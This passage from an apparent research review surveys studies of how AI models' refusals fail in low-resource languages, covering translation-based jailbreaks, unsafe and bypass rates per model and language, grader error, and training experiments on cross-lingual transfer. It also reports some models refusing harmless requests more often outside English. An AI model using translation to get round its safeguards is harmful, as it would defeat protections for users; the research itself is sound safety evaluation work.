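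That makes the choice of languages the most likely reason for most of the remaining difference. The two low-resource groups had no languages in common. Deng and colleagues used Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which have tens or hundreds of millions of speakers. The Brown group used Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, which have less text available, and developers probably had less reason to collect safety data for them.

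Deng and colleagues found that machine translation made little difference, but only in languages that Google Translate handles fairly well. Neither group had native speakers translate requests into Zulu or Hmong, so some of the 35% could still come from bad translations.

The choice of requests can also affect the unsafe rate a lot, even though it didn't in this comparison. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate in low-resource languages was about 55% in the 30-language pilot and 14.92% on MultiJail. The two tests covered different languages, but the pilot's 15 prompts were also unusually hard, and ChatGPT's average in high-resource languages fell too, from about 11% to 4.34%. The ratio of low-resource to high-resource rates on the same set of requests is somewhat more stable, at about five to one in the pilot and a little over three to one on MultiJail.

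### Ten widely spoken languages and four models

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, tested more kinds of harm and more models. Their benchmark, XSafety, has 2,800 items in each of ten languages, 200 for each of 14 kinds of safety problem. Most of the items came from a Chinese benchmark, and they removed those that only made sense in China. They translated the items with Google Translate, then had professional translators correct the text twice, which changed 15.5% of it in the first round and 3.4% in the second. Some of those changes adapted items to local culture, but the first figure still suggests that uncorrected machine translation has a fair number of faults even in major languages.

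They tested ChatGPT, Google's PaLM 2, Llama-2-chat and Vicuna, and had ChatGPT grade the answers in English translation. These are the unsafe rates, with a dash where a model didn't support the language:

| Language | ChatGPT | PaLM 2 | Llama-2-chat | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 10.3% | 14.6% | 6.0% |
| Chinese | 8.1% | 21.6% | 26.5% | 10.6% |
| Spanish | 8.5% | 14.3% | 20.7% | 11.2% |
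| Arabic | 9.2% | 17.4% | – | 56.6% |
| Russian | 12.5% | 14.1% | 17.7% | 16.7% |
| French | 13.7% | 15.4% | 16.8% | 9.4% |
| German | 14.7% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 11.7% |
| Hindi | 18.3% | 17.0% | 36.5% | 63.2% |
| Japanese | 21.0% | 29.9% | 29.0% | 39.8% |
| Bengali | 37.4% | 21.9% | – | 81.6% |
| Average without English | 15.9% | 18.7% | 23.6% | 33.4% |

Every model did worse in every other language than in English. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 9.3 points lower than PaLM 2's in English, but only 2.8 points lower on average across the other nine languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had put more work into safety, mostly in English. If so, less than half of the benefit carried over to the other languages. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

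None of these ten languages is obscure, and several are high-resource, but Wang and colleagues point out that they can still be rare in a model's training data. OpenAI hasn't published ChatGPT's mix of languages, so they used that of the older GPT-3 as a stand-in. It was 92.65% English, 1.82% French, 0.10% Chinese and less than 0.01% Bengali. They conclude that the most unsafe languages are generally those with the least pretraining data, and Bengali fits this pattern well. But ChatGPT was safer in Chinese than in French, and safer in Arabic (0.03%) than in German (1.47%). The amount of training text is a rough guide to where refusals fail, but it doesn't reliably rank the languages between the extremes.

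XSafety also measures more than refusal. One of its 14 categories tests common sense by asking the model to pick the physically dangerous option from a list. Models had the most trouble with this category across languages, but a wrong choice there reflects a misunderstood question rather than a failure to refuse. The grader could also label answers only as safe or unsafe, even when they were nonsense, which may explain part of Vicuna's 81.6% unsafe rate in Bengali. Deng and colleagues, using a different version of Vicuna and different requests, labeled 23.49% of its Bengali answers unsafe and 74.60% invalid.

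ChatGPT's grading was right 88.5% of the time in a human check of 1,400 cases. An error rate of 11.5% is a problem when many of the unsafe rates are around 10% to 15%, so Wang and colleagues had two people label 4,000 answers in eight languages and five categories. On this sample, ChatGPT's language gap (the average of the seven other languages minus English) was 8.4 points by its own grades and 6.2 by the human labels. The automatic grader therefore exaggerated the gap somewhat, but the gap remained under human grading.

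They also compared ChatGPT with GPT-4 as a grader. ChatGPT was right in 76 of 100 cases where the two disagreed, and GPT-4 usually erred by calling a safe answer unsafe. Deng and colleagues relied on GPT-4 for their main results, which could have raised their rates of unsafe answers a little, although its grades had agreed well with people's in their pilot.

In a last experiment, Wang and colleagues added an instruction telling ChatGPT to think in English first and then answer in the original language. On three of the harder categories, its average unsafe rate in Chinese, Russian, Japanese and French fell from 16.8% to 9.7%. The rate fell from 13.0% to 2.7% in Russian, but only from 23.7% to 20.3% in Japanese. At least in Russian, ChatGPT seems to have had a tendency to refuse that the plain request hadn't triggered.

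### What the researchers disclosed and left open

Yong and colleagues shared their findings with OpenAI before publishing. They described the method in full because, they argued, it was so simple and translation services so easy to use that people trying to get around the safeguards would find it anyway. Deng and colleagues released their translated requests and tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning ChatGPT on safety examples in all ten languages.

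The Brown group called their work a preliminary exploration. They wrote that they had shown that translation could get past GPT-4's safeguards, but not why. The results fit mismatched generalization, since GPT-4 could write harmful text in Zulu and often didn't refuse to. But the group tested only GPT-4, and had no version of it with different safety training for comparison.

The researchers also didn't know what caused the UNCLEAR answers. Google Translate might have garbled the requests, or GPT-4 might have understood them but been unable to write a sensible reply. To find out which, they called for studies with human translations or with requests originally written by speakers of low-resource languages.

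## Retests that control for translation, comprehension and the English baseline

Three studies from 2026 remeasured the language gap with better controls, and their results seem at first to conflict. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*) tested 61 model setups and found 22 less safe in English than in any of nine other languages. Migone (*Global Security Blind Spots*) took requests that ten models had handled safely in English and found that, in low-resource languages, each model gave harmful answers to between 21.9% and 44.4% of them on average. Marx and Dunaiski (*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*) translated harmful requests into four African languages, and only one of their seven models answered more than a tenth of them in any language.

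An unsafe rate mixes failed refusals with several other things, and the three studies handled these differently.

### What else an unsafe rate picks up

A bad translation can raise or lower the rate of unsafe answers. If the model can't tell what the user wants, it answers with nonsense and the rate falls. If the translation is fluent but loses the harmful part, the model answers an innocent question, and a grader who has the English request in mind may still call the answer unsafe. Human translation doesn't fully prevent these errors. For Zhang and colleagues, native speakers checked all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations in MultiJail. They rated 40 poor or unintelligible and found notable faults in another 66. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up, and a question about illegal drugs had become one about medicine.

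A model can also look safe because it doesn't understand a request, as GPT-4 partly did in Hmong. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) used 400 requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole, and had people label comprehension as well as harm. Most of the six models refused less often in the two Nigerian languages than in English, and harmful answers were more common. But where the models understood little, most of what looked like safe behavior was the models failing to engage with the request. In Yoruba, poor comprehension limited the models' answers more than their safety policies did.

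Graders make mistakes too, and many studies now use a language model as the grader. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) checked whether answers kept the same harm label after translation, and found that only 72.4% of 163 sampled Igbo answers did. Disagreement on that scale could hide or falsely create many of the language gaps from 2023. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) compared automatic labels with human ones on 185 answers and found less agreement on the unsafe answers, which matter most here.

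A model can refuse less often without giving more harmful answers, as *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* points out. In one experiment in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, models received a harmful request in English and opened a web page to answer it. The closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) refused 49.1% of the time when the page was in English and 43.2% when it was in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. But 9.0% of their answers about translated pages mentioned trouble with the language. That is more than the 5.9-point drop in refusals, so the drop alone doesn't show that the models became more harmful.

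Finally, models also answer some requests in English. If a model answers a request in both English and Swahili, the Swahili answer doesn't show that refusal training failed to transfer, because the model didn't refuse in English either. Some of these requests may not deserve a refusal. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the wording of MultiJail's 315 requests, and it rated 45 as mostly or entirely harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

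Researchers can correct for the English baseline by subtracting the English unsafe rate from the rate in the other language, which gives the language gap, or by excluding every request that the model answered when asked in English. The two corrections can make the same model look quite different.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

Zhang and colleagues, at Stanford, sent the MultiJail requests in all ten languages to 16 models from five developers. They ran most models at four levels of randomness, which gave 61 configurations. They sent each of the 3,150 requests ten times in each configuration, which produced about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, counting one as safe if the model refused the harmful part and offered at most general information that nobody could act on.

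The team analyzed these grades with item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates how hard a question is from how able a student is. Here the models are the students, the requests are the questions, and a safe answer is a correct one. The chance of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ( α [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] ),

where σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss and turns any number into a probability. The terms are as follows:

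- θ is the model's general tendency to answer safely.
- δ adjusts θ for one model in one language, and is negative if the model is less safe there.
- β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ is how much harder requests are in that language in general, for every model.
- τ is the extra difficulty of one particular request in one particular language.
- α is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

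In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition.

In an invented example, the film chatbot has a θ of 2, and a request has a β of 0.5 and an α of 1.5. In English, the chance that the chatbot keeps the ending secret is σ(1.5 × 1.5) = σ(2.25), or about 90%. In Portuguese, with a δ of −0.3 and a γ of 0.2, the chance is σ(1.5 × (1.7 − 0.7)) = σ(1.5), or about 82%. If the Portuguese request also uses a slang word for "ending" that the chatbot doesn't connect with its instructions, so that τ is 1, the chance drops to σ(0), or 50%. Someone who looked only at the unsafe rate would see it rise from 10% to 50% and couldn't tell that most of the rise came from one word.

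Many splits between γ and τ could fit the same data, because a language that is hard in general looks much like one in which many individual requests are hard. To fix the scale, Zhang and colleagues picked 40 requests that behaved similarly across languages and kept τ close to zero for them. They also pulled the other values of τ toward zero unless the answers gave strong evidence otherwise. In simulations, this selection worked well when equal numbers of requests became harder and easier, but it did worse than random selection when half of all requests became harder together. The split is therefore least reliable in a language where translation has damaged a large share of the requests in the same way.

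They used a single θ for all kinds of harm because models that refused one kind tended to refuse the others. On MultiJail, the strongest common factor behind the answers was about 7.4 times as strong as the next one. On XSafety the ratio was only 3.3, so a single θ fits that dataset less well.

### Models that were least safe in English

The reversal was concentrated in two model families:

| Family | Configurations | Unsafe rate over all ten languages | Configurations least safe in English |
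|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini (Google) | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok (xAI) | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

These 22 cases aren't independent, because a model behaves much the same at different levels of randomness. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16 models. DeepSeek's unsafe rate was so low that the order of its languages has little practical importance. Grok is the model whose results need explaining, because its unsafe rate was 22.0% in English, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Grok configurations that don't reason before answering had unsafe rates of 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali.

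Vicuna had also looked safer in low-resource languages in 2023, mostly because it couldn't answer in them. To check whether the same was true of Grok, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to look for signs that Grok hadn't understood the language. It found them in about 4% of the Javanese answers and 2.2% of answers across the three low-resource languages. Visible incomprehension explains very little of the reversal, since leaving these answers out raised the Javanese unsafe rate from 15.4% to 16.1%, and the English rate was still at least 6 points higher than that of any of the three.

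However, the check counted every refusal as a sign of understanding. A model that recognizes one alarming word in a Javanese request may refuse without understanding the rest. To detect this, researchers also need to test harmless requests. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small open models on both kinds of request, in English and 11 other languages. Qwen2.5-7B refused harmful requests about equally often in all of them. But it refused only 6.4% of the harmless requests in English, compared with 13.0% to 23.7% in the other languages. Testing only harmful requests would have made its refusals appear to transfer almost perfectly.

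The other model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the familiar gap between English and other languages. It refused 97.5% of harmful requests in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish, and the drop from English was statistically significant in 9 of the 11 languages. The drop was larger in Turkish than in Bengali, although Turkish has far more text online.

Grader error is a less likely explanation for Grok's reversal. Two members of the Stanford team graded 300 answers and agreed with the grader, GPT-5.2, on 93% and 97% of them. They also read 300 pairs of answers from the models that were least safe in English. Typically, the English answers complied in detail, while the answers in low-resource languages were brief refusals. Still, the choice of grader affects the absolute figures. The unsafe rate of one GPT-4o mini configuration rose from 6.6% to 9.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.2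 as the grader.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test on 53 configurations, using a sample of XSafety. English was again the least safe language for 22 of them, but not the same 22. Eight GPT configurations had joined the group, and there were eight fewer Grok ones. This confirms that English isn't always the safest language. It also makes it harder to attribute the reversal to how particular developers train their models, since the group changed with the requests.

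The researchers don't know why the reversal happens. The requests may contribute, because people wrote them in English and designed some of them to get past safeguards. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize* (2025) tested six models in ten languages and found that they were safer in high-resource languages when given plain requests, but less safe in those languages when the requests came with an attack. A request that relies on its English wording might likewise be more effective in English. But Zhang and colleagues note that every model received the same requests, so the wording can't easily explain why only some models were least safe in English.

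### What carried over between languages

The estimates of τ show which requests models no longer refused in each language. In Javanese, 44% of the requests outside the fixed set of 40 were harder to handle safely than expected from their difficulty in English and the general difficulty of Javanese. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Models also responded less consistently in low-resource languages, refusing a request in some of the ten attempts and answering it in others. A study that sends each request only once can't distinguish this inconsistency from a stable tendency to answer.

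Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ across all requests, but it mattered a good deal among the most extreme values. Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations there, when chance would have produced about two, and the faulty question about hot-wiring a car accounts for seven of the 15 highest values in the study. That question also distorts their finding that the largest gaps cluster in physical kinds of harm, led by theft, with an average τ of 4.02 among the 100 highest values. Without those seven entries, theft would average about 2.1, slightly below discrimination. The average for weapons, 2.70, doesn't depend on this question, so the pattern may still be partly real.

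Even a good translation can change a request's tone or cultural meaning. Native speakers examined 30 requests that had perfect translations but very high values of τ, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. Some mentioned American institutions, such as the FBI or Social Security numbers. Others sounded less threatening, or more formal, than they did in English. The check covered only 30 requests and relied on one person's judgment per language, and the researchers treat these mismatches as no more than a plausible reason for some of the gaps.

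They also tested whether the formula could predict which answers would be safe in a new language, by fitting it to nine languages and testing it on the tenth, with each language left out in turn. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that the formula gives a randomly chosen safe answer a higher predicted probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5. The formula's AUC averaged 0.875 over the ten languages and ranged from 0.765 to 0.910. A predictor that used only each model's overall unsafe rate reached 0.701. Leaving out τ made no difference, because τ can't be estimated for a language without answers in that language.

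Most of the improvement from 0.701 to 0.875 therefore came from knowing which requests were difficult in other languages. This is good evidence of partial transfer. A model that reliably refuses a request in nine languages will probably refuse it in the tenth, and requests that get through in one language tend to get through in others.

But AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If the formula overestimated the chance of a refusal by the same amount for every request in the new language, its AUC wouldn't change. A developer could use the formula to guess which requests were most likely to get through in a new language. But a high AUC wouldn't guarantee a good estimate of how many would get through, which was the surprising part of the 2023 Zulu result.

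### Seventy-eight low-resource languages

Migone's study covers far more languages than any of the others: English and 78 low-resource ones. It also deals with the English baseline in the stricter way, by counting only requests that the model handled safely in English:

bypass rate = requests safe in English but unsafe in the other language / requests safe in English.

Averaged across the languages, this rate ranged from 21.9% for the best of the ten models to 44.4% for the worst. Requests that a model would have answered anyway can't inflate these figures.

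However, the bypass rate counts only the failures that are new in the other language. Suppose the film chatbot is asked for 200 endings and gives away 40 in English and 30 in Portuguese. Of those 30, it kept 12 secret in English. The chatbot is safer in Portuguese overall, with an unsafe rate of 15% against 20% in English. Its bypass rate is still 12 / 160, or 7.5%, because the calculation leaves out the 22 endings that it gave away only in English. A bypass rate can't be negative, so it can't show a reversal like the one Zhang and colleagues found.

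Randomness also adds to any bypass rate. If someone asked the chatbot for the same endings in English a second time, it would probably reveal a few that it had withheld before. A second English run would show how much of the rate comes from this noise. Noise is unlikely to account for most of a rate above 20%, especially since Zhang and colleagues found that models gave the most consistent responses in English.

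The first of Migone's two warnings about the results concerns translation. Much the same language families had the highest bypass rates in most models, but their translations also tended to break down. Their high rates could reflect weak refusals, broken translations or both. The order of the languages by bypass rate differed between models, and those differences held up under every control Migone tried. This is somewhat reassuring because every model received the same broken translations, although some models may handle them better than others.

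The bypass rates are also an unreliable guide to which model is safest. Migone calculated them in three ways that should all estimate the same quantity, using the same answers each time, and nine of the ten models changed places in the ranking. The overall range of rates may still be informative.

In January, Welo Data (2026), a company that supplies multilingual data for AI training, promoted a report by Migone under the same title. According to the company, unsafe answers increased most in the Niger-Congo languages, which include Zulu and Yoruba, and in the Nilo-Saharan languages. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) reported that the rate of unsafe answers was 20 to 25 percentage points higher than in English for the most vulnerable group of models and about 15 points higher for a less vulnerable group. It found no meaningful effect of word order and attributed the pattern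 to how much data each language family has. That explanation is plausible, but Welo Data has a commercial interest in it because it sells such data.

### Plain translation in four African languages

Marx and Dunaiski, at Stellenbosch University, tested Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. They translated MultiJail's requests with Google Translate, translated them back into English, and compared the result with the original on three standard similarity measures. They kept only the requests that scored more than one standard deviation above the average on all three. This left 47 of 314 requests, which they sent to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They classified the answers by hand.

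Only DeepSeek-V3 had an unsafe rate above 10% in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. On so few requests, those rates amount to about eight answers and six. English had the lowest rate for every model, so the reversal that Zhang and colleagues found in newer Grok and DeepSeek models didn't appear here. (Harmful conversations spread over several turns got through far more often, in English too.)

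The filter sensibly excludes bad translations, but it leaves a small and probably unusual set of requests. Short, simple sentences tend to survive a round trip through Google Translate better than long or idiomatic ones. If a model's true unsafe rate were 10%, a test with 47 requests could easily produce anywhere from one to nine harmful answers.

Marx and Dunaiski found no significant effect of language on whether an answer was harmful (p = 0.089) and concluded that language doesn't determine this. But with so few harmful answers, their test could easily have missed a real difference. Language did clearly affect the type of answer overall, including how often models gave unrelated or nonsensical replies.

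They also argue that plain translation used to work much better, and say that Deng and colleagues found an unsafe rate of 83.49% for ChatGPT in Swahili in 2023. But the rate for plainly translated requests was only 7.94%. The higher figure almost certainly comes from the test with an added jailbreak prompt, where Deng and colleagues report that ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 72.06% in English and averaged 80.92% in the other languages, so 83.49% for Swahili would fit.

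The comparable rates for Swahili are therefore 7.94% in 2023 and up to 13.0% in the new test, which give no sign that models have become safer in that language. Marx and Dunaiski may still be right that plain translation gets few harmful answers in these languages, but their comparison doesn't show that the rate has fallen.

The Zulu results are better evidence of a decline. Yong and colleagues measured 53% for GPT-4 in 2023, and no model in the new test went above 17.4%. The size of the decline is uncertain because the two studies used different requests and only the new one filtered out bad translations, but those differences would have to be very large to explain all of it.

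Results on MultiJail suggest more modest progress. In 2023, the unsafe rate averaged over the ten languages was about 9.2% for ChatGPT and 5.5% for GPT-4. The small GPT models that Zhang and colleagues later tested had rates between 4.2% and 6.6%. These small models were about as safe on these requests as OpenAI's best model of 2023, though the two teams graded answers differently.

### How the results fit together

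The findings conflict partly because the studies measure different things. Zhang and colleagues compare overall unsafe rates when they report that English was the least safe language for Grok. Migone measures how often a model refuses a request in English but not in another language. Both results can occur in the same model, as they did in the film chatbot.

But the choice of measure can't explain why Migone's rates are so much higher. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 6% of requests in Swahili and handles 95% of them safely in English. Its bypass rate is highest if all the requests it answered harmfully in Swahili were ones it handled safely in English, and even then the rate is only 0.06 / 0.95, or 6.3%. Most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested had overall rates of about this size, so counting only the requests they handled safely in English would not raise their rates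 to 22%, let alone 44%.

The languages tested are the most likely source of much of the difference, as they were in 2023. MultiJail's three low-resource languages are all widely spoken, while Migone's 78 must include many with far less text. Ivanova found that compliance can vary widely between languages within a single model. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. An automatic classifier produced these figures, and some of the compliant answers may have been too confused to be useful. Still, testing this model only in English and Belarusian would not have shown how often it complied in Tajik.

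Translation probably widens the difference further. Marx and Dunaiski kept only the cleanest translations, the native speakers who translated MultiJail made mistakes in about one request in ten, and Migone warns that translations into some languages broke down. A model may answer a harmful request because a broken translation hid the harm, which would not be a failure of refusal. But the rarest languages may also have both the worst translations and the weakest refusals. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having native speakers translate the same requests into a few dozen of Migone's languages.

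A gap in refusals remains after these corrections in at least some models and languages. Llama-3.1-8B refused less often in Turkish and Bengali, even though it understood and wrote both well enough for graders to assess its answers in those languages. GPT models often had their highest unsafe rates in Swahili or Javanese. But the gap isn't universal, and for languages with as many speakers as Bengali or Swahili it is often only a few percentage points. The very high unsafe rates come from languages with much less text, where the measurements are also least reliable.

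### Models and harms without good tests

Most of the models in these studies were small or cheap. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano from OpenAI; Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic; and only Flash models from Google. Marx and Dunaiski included the larger GPT-4o, but it dates from 2024. Neither study tested the strongest models that these companies offer in late 2026. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, the more recent GPT-5.4 mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests, whichever parts of the request were in Spanish or Chinese, but we can't infer from this how it handles Zulu or Tajik.

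Reviews of the field can't fill the gap. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and concluded that models remain less safe in low-resource languages. They also found that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than languages of other regions. But they repeat the older 79% figure for GPT-4 without mentioning that it is a combined rate, which can mislead readers.

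Translated English requests also miss harms that nobody would think to ask about in English. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, presented toxic local products as safe for people when answering questions in Hausa. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, notes that the same output may carry little risk in one setting and be dangerous in another. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) An unsafe rate calculated from one English list of requests doesn't account for these differences.

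Tests written by speakers of the languages are beginning to appear. In March 2026 the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, and the data-science platform Zindi invited people across Africa to try to make models misbehave in African languages. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, 320 participants made more than 42,000 attempts, and the organizers published 4,216 validated tests in July. A third are in Swahili, 6.4% in Zulu, and the rest in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo, Afrikaans, Amharic and Akan. Many use role play or indirect requests, so they test more than whether refusals carry over to plain questions. The organizers published no results for any model.

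## Experiments that vary the languages of safety training

OpenAI and other companies keep their safety data private, so researchers who study the effect of training languages use open models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. They choose the languages of the safety examples, then test the model in those languages and in others. In one experiment, safety training in English didn't help at all in French, but in others, models refused requests in languages that the safety examples didn't include.

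### Teaching LLaMA2 to refuse in ten languages

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, started from LLaMA2-7B, a pretrained Meta model with 7 billion parameters and no refusal training. They took safety examples from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people marked the better of two answers to a prompt, and machine-translated the examples into other languages. They tested five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Urdu, Halh Mongolian and Kamba, a language of Kenya).

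The test requests came from AdvBench, and GPT-4 sorted the translated answers into harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant replies. This gave two measures:

harmful rate = harmful answers / (harmful answers + refusals)

following rate = 1 − irrelevant answers / all answers

The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant replies, as does the share of clear answers that came to about 86% for GPT-4 in Hmong. Multiplying the harmful rate by the following rate gives the share of all answers that are harmful. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4 had a harmful rate of 38% and a following rate of 72% in Igbo, so about 27% of all its answers were harmful. Its harmful rate was at least 25% in all nine low-resource languages they tested and at most 2% in nine high-resource ones.

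These are LLaMA2's average harmful rates after different kinds of training:

| Training | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Supervised, all ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Supervised, then RLHF, all ten languages | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Supervised, English only | 65.6% | 81.6% |
| RLHF, English only | 68.2% | 79.2% |
| Supervised, Kamba only | 74.8% | 81.0% |
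| RLHF, Kamba only | 74.6% | 80.8% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Supervised training in English halved the rate of harmful responses in English, from 86% to 43%. In Chinese, Spanish and Portuguese the rate fell by only 6 to 8 points, and in French it rose by 6. The average for low-resource languages rose slightly.

Training in all ten languages worked better, but low-resource languages gained about 10 points and high-resource ones 20, even though every language had the same examples. RLHF then undid much of the improvement. The reward model scored the better answer higher 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, where chance would give 50%. In the low-resource languages, reinforcement learning was therefore training LLaMA2 to maximize a score unrelated to harm.

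Meta's chat version had the lowest harmful rates, but in high-resource languages its ordinary unsafe rate was higher than untrained LLaMA2's. Untrained LLaMA2 mostly rambled, and its following rate in those languages was only 33%, so about 25% of all its answers were harmful. The chat version's following rate was 91%, and about 32% of its answers were harmful. By that measure, Meta's training made the model worse, because it learned to stay on the subject as well as to refuse. The comparisons between rows are more trustworthy than the rates themselves, which may be too high. Deng and colleagues had measured an unsafe rate of about 2% for Llama-2-chat in high-resource languages, and Shen and colleagues couldn't afford a high-quality human check of GPT-4's grades.

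### Was pretraining the bottleneck?

Shen and colleagues concluded that the problem lay in pretraining. Before any safety training, LLaMA2 was about equally harmful in high-resource and low-resource languages. Safety training then opened a 13-point gap, even though each language had the same refusal examples. Supervised training on Kamba alone also didn't help in Kamba, where the harmful rate went from 74% to 75%. A shortage of refusal examples can't explain this result. Shen and colleagues think LLaMA2 had been pretrained on too little Kamba to learn from examples written in it.

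This complicates the account in *Jailbroken*, because supplying safety examples should close the gap if mismatched generalization is only a matter of missing examples. However, *Jailbroken* describes abilities that a model already has, and LLaMA2's following rate in Kamba was only 29%. A model may need to be fairly capable in a language before refusal examples in that language help. If so, the language gap could come from a lack of refusal examples in Zulu for GPT-4 and from a lack of ability in Kamba for LLaMA2.

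The most direct test of the pretraining idea gave it little support. Shen and colleagues repeated the ten-language supervised training on ALMA, a version of LLaMA2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both the low-resource and the high-resource languages. If a lack of pretraining text were the main obstacle, the low-resource languages should have improved more.

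Poor translation could also explain the Kamba result. The same small translation model produced the Kamba training examples and test. If its translations were garbled, LLaMA2 would have learned little from the examples, however well it knew Kamba. The researchers acknowledged that translation added noise to their measurements, but they had no human translations for comparison.

### Less toxic text in seventeen languages

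Five months later, an experiment with English-only training had a very different result. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models to avoid toxic text such as insults and threats. They used 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. (Yong and Bach had also worked on the 2023 test of GPT-4.)

Their method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model to lower

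−log σ( β log[ π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ] − β log[ π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ] ),

where y₁ is the preferred continuation of prompt x, y₂ is the other one, π is the model in training and π₀ is the same model before training. This is the loss of InstructGPT's reward model, except that each reward is now a measure of how much likelier the model has become to write that text. Training lowers the loss by making the non-toxic continuation more likely, relative to where it started, than the toxic one.

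For the test, each model wrote 25 short continuations of each toxic prompt in 17 languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian and Indonesian. The Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored them. These are the chances that at least one of the 25 was toxic:

| Model | Before | After English-only training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
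| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues trained under 2% of those models' parameters to save computing power. The training also made the text somewhat less fluent and, in the largest models, more repetitive. BLOOM-7.1B, which has 7.1 billion parameters, kept its scores on three knowledge and reasoning tests in four languages. Its scores on one of these tests, MMLU, could not have fallen much, because they were only 27% to 29% before the training, barely better than guessing.

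The researchers looked inside the models for the reason. Part of each layer of a language model, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works roughly like a large set of detectors. With x as the model's internal representation of the text so far, its output is

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where aⱼ = f(kⱼ · x).

Each key vector kⱼ responds to some pattern in the text, and f turns the strength of the match into an activation aⱼ. The value vector vⱼ then makes certain next words more likely, in proportion to aⱼ. Li and colleagues found value vectors that promoted toxic words in several languages, and the corresponding key vectors responded to toxic prompts in several languages. They call this dual multilinguality. Training in English reduced the activations, and because the languages shared these vectors, it reduced toxic words in the other languages too.

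Under this mechanism, transfer should be weaker for languages that share less with English inside the model. To test this, the researchers measured how accurately a model could match sentences with their translations. This accuracy correlated strongly with how much toxicity fell in each language. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. One possible reason the researchers give is that mGPT had less pretraining text in these languages and represented them less like English, so pretraining seems to matter here too.

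### Why one behavior transferred better

Both experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. English-only RLHF lowered its rate of harmful responses by an average of only 5 points in Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, while English-only DPO cut its chance of producing a toxic continuation by more than half across 17 languages. Pretraining can't account for this difference, since it was the same in both cases.

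How well safety training carries over to other languages probably depends largely on the behavior being trained. A model can avoid many toxic texts by making toxic words less likely at each step. Requests for help with a crime often contain only ordinary words, so to refuse one, the model has to recognize what the whole request is for and then switch to a different kind of answer. Suppose the developer of the film chatbot trains it in English not to swear and not to reveal endings. The ban on swearing could carry over to Portuguese through a few detectors for swear words that work in both languages. The ban on revealing endings would require more than that, because nothing in the words "he wakes up in his own bed" marks them as an ending.

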